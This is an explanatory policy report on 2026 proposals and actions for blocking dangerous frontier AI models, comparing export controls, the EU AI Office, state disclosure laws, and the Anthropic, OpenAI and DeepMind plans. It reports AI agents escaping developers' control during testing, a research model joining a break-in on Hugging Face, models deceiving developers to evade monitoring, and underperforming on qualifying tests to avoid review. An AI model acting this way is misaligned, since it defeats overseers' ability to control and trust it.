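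The department relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. But the June letter covered people from every foreign country. The department had also never treated access to an AI model as an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Its advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 had treated remote use of software as outside export law, and Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to cover it.

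The legal dispute is mainly about whether answering a foreigner's prompt exports anything. The user receives text but not the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. The government's best argument is probably *distillation*, in which a rival trains its own model on a huge number of another model's answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation to reconstructing source code from a finished computer program. That is also possible, though laborious, yet export rules don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

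The Commerce Department withdrew its licence requirement before any court had settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Three days later the department let some trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

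### How Washington delayed GPT-5.6

OpenAI received a request, not a legal order. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy asked it to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved partners, according to an Axios report cited in *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6* (Raj, 2026). OpenAI agreed on 26 June and gave the government its partners' details. Altman had welcomed the June order because it "gets the balance right", but he now objected to "the government picking the customers", according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

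The delay lasted 13 days. According to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, and the public launch followed on 9 July. Axios reported that the Commerce Department had approved the launch, but Reuters could not verify this at the time.

No law required OpenAI to wait. The company said co-operating was the quickest way to a wide release, but it had also just seen Anthropic lose its two best products for two weeks. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

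In practice, Washington can already influence releases. Trump administration officials privately admit that a completely hands-off policy is untenable, according to Axios. But export controls are a poor tool for blocking a dangerous model, because they cover only foreigners. The June letter shut the models down for Americans too, but only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. A developer that checked nationality could keep selling to Americans. Companies also had no published standard to meet, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed with Trump in September added no legal power to block a model.

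### Testing in Britain and enforcement in the EU

Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work to CAISI. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before release. In 2026 it helped test Fable 5's safeguards. But it has no statutory power to demand a model or delay a launch, and a developer can withhold its internal research models from the institute entirely. Its findings can still embarrass a company or help it fix a fault.

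The EU's AI Office has legal powers that the British and American institutes lack. It is part of the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The makers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce serious risks, test their models and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had several ways to enforce these duties:

- It can demand documents and other information from a developer.
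- If that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model.
- It can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

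The AI Office has begun with requests for information, and the Commission can fine a developer that gives false or incomplete answers.

These powers are far more clearly defined than the ones Washington used in June, but they are not a licensing system. A developer can launch a model in the EU without permission, so the Commission can usually withdraw a dangerous one only after people have started using it. Even then, the model would stay on sale outside the EU. The AI Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, which is when the break-ins of 2026 happened.

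### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 was the first American law for developers of frontier models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). It took effect in January 2026 and mainly helps the state monitor developers. Large developers must follow the safety procedures they publish and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law sets no minimum standard for the procedures, so a company that promises little may comply more easily than one that promises a lot.

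The law's definition of an incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model's deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. California defines a catastrophe as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did little known damage, so it is debatable whether OpenAI had to report it under SB 53.

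In November a panel of experts appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that developers report more kinds of incident, and do so within 48 hours. It also recommended that the state license auditors and have the power to order an emergency shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. State legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December.

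New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will work in much the same way. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the state's financial regulator will house a new office to oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are small sums for the largest developers, which will probably worry more about publicity.

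### Investigating and suing after the event

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, so it could act against a developer that made false promises about safety, even though Congress has passed no law on frontier models. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the ban. It would normally seek a settlement or an order restricting the company's future conduct, and could then fine the company for breaking that order.

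California went beyond investigating on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying the company had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about safety, and that its testing was a *public nuisance*, an old legal category for conduct that harms a whole community. Neither claim depends on SB 53's narrow definition of an incident.

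According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google lend this some support, but they would not excuse OpenAI if its own statements about safety were misleading. Bonta is also challenging an industry that his state depends on. Investment in AI companies, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, has helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus.

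The suit asks for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If each of the 80 episodes counted once, the total would be only $200,000 per defendant, though the court could count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people OpenAI misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and he wants a judge to order changes to its practices, which could include its internal testing. Getting such an order could take a very long time. A public nuisance case that Californian cities and counties brought against lead paint makers began in 2000 and ended with a settlement in 2019.

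## Should a government agency be able to block a model?

Anthropic proposed a federal power to block dangerous models on 10 June 2026, two days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had asked for published criteria, evidence from outside evaluators and a quick route to the courts. The department's letter contained no criteria that a developer could have checked in advance.

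Amodei modelled his proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential* on aviation regulation, and Anthropic (2026) published the details at the same time in its *Advanced AI Framework*. Amodei wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of a model that falls short of high safety standards, while the framework gives lawmakers a range of options and suggests they could start with a lighter one.

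### How Anthropic's framework would treat one model

Imagine a model called Heron, whose maker earns $2 billion a year from AI. The framework covers a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps a computer performs. The developer must also be large, with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. A common rule of thumb for the computing power is:

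training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Parameters* are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *tokens* are the word fragments it learns from. If Heron has 400 billion parameters and its maker trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the total is 3.6 × 10^25, so the rules apply. The rules would not apply to a start-up that built an identical model on a smaller budget. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and suggests a threshold based on abilities may make sense later.

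Heron's maker would test it for four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Suppose the company finds that Heron could give a beginner serious help with making a pathogen, but that its filters stop nearly all such requests. The company would have to summarize these results in a *system card*, a document published with the model. It would also have to publish a safety framework and, every six months, a report on the risks from all its models, including any much riskier ones it uses only internally. It could remove trade secrets and dangerous details, but would have to say what kind of information it removed.

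The company would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the agency. Anthropic's definition of an incident closely follows the one in California's SB 53, so it is just as doubtful whether OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face.

Within six months of the law passing, the company would also need an outside evaluator with no financial interest in it. The evaluator could read the unredacted reports, use the company's most capable models and question its staff, and would then publish its own view of the risks. Developers might look for a lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. A common industry fund could pay them. Amodei would accept either a government agency or government-authorised private organisations in this role.

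Suppose the evaluator finds an easy way around Heron's filters. Under the main option in the framework, the agency could act on any of four grounds:

- The developer did not complete or publish the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards working.

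Heron meets the last condition. The agency could seek a fine, or bar the company from releasing more covered models until it fixed the problem. In an extreme case, it could restrict access to Heron itself. Anthropic suggests the agency might have to go to court for any of these remedies, with temporary orders for emergencies. Developers could challenge a decision through a fast-track review. Separate penalties for skipping tests or failing to report incidents would rise with repeated violations and the developer's worldwide revenue, though the framework has no figures for them.

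The process is weaker than Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggests, because the framework doesn't require Heron's maker to wait for the evaluator before launching. The public could use the model for months before an outsider published anything about it. The agency would also depend heavily on the evaluator, because one of Anthropic's suggested safeguards would prevent officials from acting on their own assessment of risk. If government scientists found a flaw that the evaluator had missed, the agency could object only to the evaluator's qualifications, time or access. That safeguard would have ruled out something like the Commerce Department's June letter, and could also stop officials from acting when they were right.

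By October Anthropic had turned the framework into a draft bill and was showing it privately to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* lists the main terms, which *Politico* first reported. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, but only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department.

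This test is harder to meet than "significant risk", the phrase in the June framework. Heron might help somebody make a pathogen, but the department would struggle to prove that the danger was imminent before it knew of anyone planning an attack. The reported terms also include a number for the harm but not for its probability, so a judge might have to decide whether a 1% chance of a thousand deaths is enough.

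The draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, which would protect Anthropic from a repeat of the events of June. It would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic said in June that Congress should displace state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill reflects the framework, but the narrow blocking power makes it doubtful that the bill meets that condition. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House.

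### OpenAI's test without a veto

OpenAI published its own blueprint eight days before Anthropic's. Khan (2026) reviewed it clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* for the Institute for Security and Technology. OpenAI wants Congress to turn the main parts of the California, New York and Illinois safety laws into federal law and then override state laws on the same risks, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Large developers would have to publish their safety procedures, report critical incidents and hire an independent auditor every year.

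Once CAISI, the government's testing body, had enough staff and expertise, it would evaluate the most capable models before their release. It could recommend changes but not block a release. If it found the way around Heron's filters, the company could publish the finding, explain why it disagreed and launch anyway. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the company could launch without waiting for the result.

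OpenAI's plan is stricter than Anthropic's about timing, since government scientists would normally see Heron before the public did, but Anthropic's gives the government more power once someone finds a problem. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September, though its June blueprint already included compulsory tests and audits. Whether the government could block a release is a separate question from whether tests and audits are compulsory.

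OpenAI would withhold that power because it believes no single institution should be the gatekeeper. Khan agrees that this concern is legitimate, but points out that disclosure won't prevent a release that CAISI has warned against, and that suing a developer after a catastrophe won't undo it. She also notes that the deadline would make the test weakest when CAISI was busiest. Congress could give CAISI a limited extension. An early House draft implied a budget of about $100 million a year for the centre. Khan thinks CAISI would be shorter of experts than of computers, since AI companies can pay experts far more. CAISI's trouble keeping a director supports her doubts about its capacity.

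Khan's most important finding is that OpenAI's blueprint specifies preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, much more fully than the measurements and auditors that the federal system would need. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI has begun to improve itself. The blueprint doesn't define "severe risk", though the rules for evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on it, and hardly anyone is qualified to audit a frontier developer. If Congress preempted state laws before these gaps were filled, the country could spend years without working rules at either the state or federal level.

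OpenAI's blueprint partly addresses this by tying preemption to having a comprehensive federal framework "in place". But that could mean only that Congress has passed the law. To show how long implementation can take, Khan cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, officials still hadn't settled what counted as a reportable incident. Congress could avoid a gap in regulation by keeping state laws in force until CAISI had completed, say, its first ten evaluations.

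She also questions whether private auditors are necessary. They make sense when the government has too many products to inspect itself, but there are only about five frontier developers, so government staff might be able to do the work sooner. Those staff would still need good tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods with the companies, and Khan warns that a neutral law with benchmarks written by the industry would in effect be an industry regime.

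### What Congress has proposed

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. They then left for the midterm elections without passing a federal AI law. The main proposals on dangerous models differ in how much power they would give the government:

- *The Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill.* The senators introduced their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that released an advanced model without taking part. A year later they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported.
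- *The Senate negotiators' draft.* It would give AI companies a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. It would also let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- *The Secure AI Development Act.* Senator Mark Warner's July bill would create a framework for testing models before release and a voluntary system for reporting incidents, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
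- *The AI Kill Switch Act.* Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want developers to maintain a way of shutting their systems down. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) notes that this could include cutting off users.
- *A ban on superintelligence.* Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans in September for a permanent ban on systems that match or exceed human mental abilities. Under such a wide definition, the ban might stop most frontier development.
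- *The SAFE AI Act.* Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November. They propose compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties, plus an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could set stricter rules. The sponsors are still writing the bill, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

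Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. She may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, according to a *Politico* report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new session begins in January will lapse. Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House, enough to pass a bill there, and at least 56 in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Trump could also veto a bill. In September he called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", and asked when business leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, normally 290 representatives and 67 senators. Even if every Democrat voted to override, about 31 Republicans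 in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them. An AI law will therefore probably need either Trump's consent or the votes of many Republicans willing to oppose him.

### What the comparison with aviation leaves out

An aircraft manufacturer normally needs an experimental certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before flying a prototype. The FAA then issues a *type certificate* for the design if the manufacturer shows through analysis, ground tests and test flights that it meets published rules. Each aircraft also needs its own certificate before it carries passengers. If a fault appears later, the FAA can order repairs or ground the whole fleet.

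An airline cannot use a new aircraft until the FAA approves it, whereas Anthropic's framework would let a developer launch a model unless the government objected. The framework also has no equivalent of the FAA's experimental certificate for test flights, although the break-ins of 2026 all happened during tests. A closer copy of the FAA system would make a developer prove that a test environment was sealed before testing a model's hacking ability there. That would do more to prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face than a check just before public release.

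The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part of an aircraft, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of the certification. These employees know the designs well, but the manufacturer pays them. The danger of this arrangement became clear with the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017 after about five years of review. The MAX was officially a new version of an aircraft from the 1960s, so the review concentrated on what Boeing had changed.

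One change was MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing's early design let the software move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software rely on a single sensor. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the higher limit, but important certification engineers did not. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would react to a fault within four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator.

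In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, which crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia and killed 346 people. Congressional investigators later found that Boeing employees with authority to act for the FAA had known about some of the problems and failed to pass them on. The FAA also failed in a decision it had not delegated. After the first crash, its own analysis suggested that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency had the power to ground the fleet, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded them only after the second crash.

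Anthropic's outside evaluators would be more independent than Boeing's employees were, but they could still miss a change that a developer thought too small to mention. Anthropic's framework requires a new system card only when a model is materially more capable than earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards, and the developer would judge this first. OpenAI also wants to exempt some new versions from a fresh evaluation. A few weeks of extra training, or access to a new tool, could make a model much more dangerous without making it seem like a new product. The evaluator would need records of such changes as well as access to the version the developer chose to submit.

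Aviation regulators also know far more about the risks they are checking for. The usual standard for airliners is that a system should fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate this from the failure rates of parts and decades of accident reports. No evaluator can produce a comparable figure for Heron, because nobody knows how often people will try to misuse it or in what ways. A five-year review would also be useless for a model that its maker plans to replace within months.

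The FAA can ground an aircraft, but no agency can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, or a closed one once it has been stolen. The case for checking before release is therefore stronger for some AI models than for aircraft, even though the available tests are much worse. An agency could begin by requiring measures it can verify, such as sealed test environments, protection against theft and a working shutdown procedure. It could leave harder judgements about a model's overall risk until the tests improve.

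### Can an American agency be independent of the president?

Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks supporters of an AI agency should take this as a warning. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), he argues that almost any federal regulator would now answer to the White House.

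His argument rests on *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Supreme Court decided 6–3 on 29 June. In 2025 Trump had fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although a 1914 law allowed a president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The court had upheld that protection in 1935, but it now struck it down because the FTC makes binding rules, judges cases and sues on the government's behalf, which the majority considered executive powers. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) explains that the decision casts doubt on similar protections at dozens of agencies. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that such officials "exercise the president's power, not their own", according to Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026).

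Congress could still create a bipartisan AI commission, but if the commission had power to block models, Congress probably couldn't stop a president from firing its members. The court left open possible exceptions for the Federal Reserve and for bodies with no executive power. An agency that only investigated and published might qualify for the second exception, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent lists the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents without regulating anyone, among the agencies now at risk.

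Gadinis would have standards written outside the government. His model is accounting, where professional bodies set up an international committee in London in 1973 to write common rules. For years the committee was effectively a club, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 an independent board replaced it. The new board's members worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and received their salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but it has no say over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards.

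For AI, Gadinis wants a similar board to write the standards and independent auditors to check that developers follow them. He says the safety frameworks and system cards that developers publish already provide much of the raw material. He doesn't trust internal governance on its own, and points to OpenAI's non-profit board, which was supposed to keep the chief executive in check but collapsed when it confronted him. The proposal partly resembles the industry-funded body that Demis Hassabis wants, though Gadinis is more worried about federal control.

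Such a board would be safe from a president's power to fire its members, but it couldn't stop a dangerous model. Accounting standards matter because securities regulators can punish listed companies that ignore them. In the United States that regulator is the SEC, which is also on Sotomayor's list. Pressure from the SEC also turned the London club into an independent board. A private AI board would need some outside authority to make developers obey, and the obvious candidate is the kind of federal agency that Gadinis distrusts. Large customers, insurers and foreign governments could require compliance instead, but a developer might decide to do without their business.

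Gadinis may also overstate how much the ruling changes. For decades, the FAA and the Food and Drug Administration have been part of departments whose heads the president can fire, yet both still refuse to approve some products. Their published rules, expert staff and exposure to lawsuits make it harder for a president to decide individual cases. But those protections have limits. Boeing's chief executive telephoned Trump to vouch for the safety of the 737 MAX, and the next day Trump himself announced that the United States was grounding it. A new AI agency, with no settled standards and few experienced staff, would find it harder to resist such pressure.

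A judge whom the president cannot fire could refuse to let officials block a model to favour a rival or punish its maker. Anthropic has reason to want this protection, because the Trump administration barred it from Pentagon work in February and restricted its models in June. But under Anthropic's October draft bill, a judge could act only if the Commerce Department asked. If a president told the department to leave a friendly company alone, nobody else could use the bill to stop that company's model.

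State officials could fill part of that gap, because they don't answer to the president. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack without needing permission from Washington. A federal law that overrode state powers over the same risks could leave the decision to sue to officials the president can fire. The SAFE AI Act would avoid this by letting states adopt stronger protections, while the Senate negotiators' draft would override state AI laws.

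## Could an industry-funded standards body do it?

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body for the United States, which AI companies would fund. About five weeks earlier, Amodei had asked for the federal government to have the power to block models. Hassabis's proposed body would be a private organisation under federal supervision, like FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Its review of new models would be voluntary at first and could become compulsory later.

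### How the body would work

AI companies would provide most of the money. Hassabis thinks the body would need a large budget because it would compete with those companies for experts and need a lot of computing power for its tests. His essay proposes board seats for independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* that independent members should be in the majority, ideally including winners of the Turing Award, computing's most famous prize. Industry and government would also have seats. He did not say who would choose the independent members, which could matter as much as their number.

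The body would choose a set of benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) and set a threshold for them. A model that reached the threshold would be "Frontier-class" and its developer a "Frontier Lab". Unlike Anthropic's rules, this threshold would cover a start-up that built a copy of Heron, the imaginary model in the previous section. It would also apply to foreign and open-weight models.

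A developer could avoid review under this threshold by making its model do badly on the qualifying tests. Hassabis expects developers to want the label, which he told Axios would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset". He may be right while the review is voluntary and quick, but the label would be less attractive once failing the review could stop a launch.

Heron's maker would first share the model with the body up to 30 days before release. Since 30 days is a maximum, a company that shared its model only a week before release would still be following the plan. The testers would check for hacking, biological threats and other dangerous abilities, working with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories where national security was at stake. They could also check whether the model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. At first they would develop the tests with the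 companies and update them perhaps every three months. Eventually they would write secret tests of their own, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to do well on them without making it any safer.

During the voluntary stage, Heron's maker could launch the model even if the testers found an easy way around its filters. Once the testing had proved "effective and robust", every frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the American market. That rule is stricter than what Anthropic or OpenAI proposed, since neither would require a model to pass before launch.

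Hassabis also says the body could coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs if the danger became serious enough, but he doesn't explain how this would work. It might, for instance, ask them all to limit the size of their training runs. This is the only part of the plan that would clearly restrain models still in development. A review before release would have missed the research model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

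### Where FINRA's power comes from

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation, but US federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one open to brokerages in general. It has more than 3,000 member firms, which employ more than 600,000 brokers. A firm that loses its membership usually loses its business, so members take FINRA's rules seriously.

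FINRA's members also fund it, through fees based on factors such as revenue, number of staff and trading volume. Its income exceeds $1 billion a year. It keeps the fines it collects, though its own policy is not to consider them when setting staff pay.

FINRA normally has to send a proposed rule to its supervisor, the SEC, which asks for public comments and then approves or rejects it. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules without being asked. Congress created this arrangement in 1938, when the SEC was four years old and could not hope to police thousands of small dealers by itself. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door.

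Suppose a brokerage sells risky investments to retired people who don't understand them. FINRA's examiners can demand its records and question its staff, and FINRA can bar anyone who refuses. Most firms then settle. If this one doesn't, a panel hears the case, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine the firm, make it repay its customers, or suspend or expel it. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA and can remove its officers for serious failures.

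Kahn (2026) writes in *A FINRA for AI?* that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to industry-funded standards bodies and oversee them. That seems too narrow, since the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises a similar body for futures traders, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises one for the electricity grid, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC).

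NERC may be a better model for AI than FINRA because its main purpose is to prevent a disaster that would hurt the general public, while FINRA's is to stop brokers from cheating their customers. Congress provided for a body of this kind in 2005, two years after a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. NERC writes and enforces standards for keeping the grid running, including cybersecurity standards, subject to the energy commission's approval.

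### What would need a new law

The voluntary part of Hassabis's plan could start without Congress. Developers could found a non-profit, pay into it and let it test their models. The National Laboratories could help under agreements like those CAISI already has. The non-profit could write standards, publish its test results and expel members that ignored the standards, but an expelled developer could keep selling its models.

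Congress would have to supply most of what makes FINRA effective:

- *Compulsory review.* No existing law makes a developer join a standards body or pass its tests before a launch.
- *Access to records.* FINRA's examiners can insist on seeing a member's files because the firm cannot afford to be expelled. An AI company could turn the examiners away, or leave.
- *A supervisor.* The SEC's power to register such associations covers brokers and dealers. It could perhaps make listed AI companies tell investors whether their models had passed, but it has no authority to approve safety standards for AI.
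- *A coordinated slowdown.* Competitors that agree to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law. Courts have exempted some securities rules from antitrust claims because the SEC oversees them, but AI companies have no such protection.

Even with a new law, a court might block a private body from refusing a launch. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington found that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the Constitution limits a private body's use of government power without supervision. A private body that refused to let Heron launch might face the same objection, though delaying one product does less damage than shutting a firm out of its industry. Congress could reduce the legal risk by giving a federal official a few days to confirm or overturn each refusal. But that official would probably answer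 to the president, which Gadinis wanted to avoid by using a private board.

An industry-funded body would also depend heavily on each company's fees, because the industry is so small. FINRA has so many members that it can expel one without losing much of its fee income, but Khan counts only about five frontier developers. If five companies split a $500 million budget equally, each would pay $100 million, and the body would lose a fifth of its income if one left. That risk would influence the body even if no company openly threatened to leave. Fees fixed by law would mostly solve this.

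FINRA also has little experience of the hardest job in Hassabis's plan, the compulsory review. FINRA mainly polices how brokers behave and doesn't decide whether a share or bond is safe enough to sell. The review would be closer to drug approval.

### FINRA's record

Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly criticised FINRA for favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it is supposed to protect. Whistleblowers have accused it of doing little about problem brokers at large firms such as JPMorgan Chase. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, thinks its fines are too low. According to Kahn, Bennett said that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply.

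FINRA's largest fine was the $57 million it imposed on the trading app Robinhood in 2021, when it also made Robinhood pay customers about $13 million. The fine was about 6% of Robinhood's revenue the year before, which was just under $1 billion. But Google's parent company, Alphabet, takes in $57 million in less than two hours. Penalties for AI developers would need to rise with revenue, as the EU's do, or the companies could treat them as a running cost.

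Another criticism comes from SLCG Economic Consulting, a firm that advises on securities lawsuits. FINRA had gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but SLCG found that FINRA labeled none in the first year. SLCG analyzed public records and found at least 13 brokerages that deserved the label, based on customer complaints, past trouble with regulators and links to brokers from expelled firms.

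FINRA has a reasonable answer to part of this. When a firm's record is bad enough, FINRA reviews its circumstances before deciding whether to apply the label, and gives the firm one chance to reduce its staff and so fall below the threshold. The rule aims to make firms clean up before they face restrictions, so an empty list after a year might mean that the procedure was slow or that the warning had worked. But FINRA does not name the firms it reviews and clears, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it was being patient or lenient. An AI standards body could avoid this doubt by publishing its reasons whenever it passed a model that had crossed a warning threshold.

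FINRA costs taxpayers nothing, people from outside the industry outnumber insiders on its board, and it bars more than a hundred people from the trade in a typical year. The SEC would struggle to inspect so many brokerages without it. Government regulators have also missed some of the same frauds as FINRA. Allen Stanford, a Texan financier, ran a $7 billion fraud by selling certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua. A committee of FINRA's board found in 2009 that at least five sources had given FINRA credible warnings about Stanford between 2003 and 2005. FINRA's staff failed to act, partly because they doubted that they had authority over the certificates. The SEC, which collects no membership fees from brokerages, had suspected Stanford since the 1990s but was no quicker to stop him.

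Stanford's case suggests that industry money is only one danger. An AI body with authority over releases might hesitate in the same way about a research model behaving strangely inside a company. It would need explicit authority over internal models, which Hassabis's plan does not provide.

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, an article for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Steele (2026) draws on lessons from finance to argue that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow part in governing AI but cannot replace public oversight. Hassabis could agree, since he wants federal supervision. But the supervisor would need its own technical experts, or it would have to take the standards body's word for whether a model was safe.

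### Five design problems

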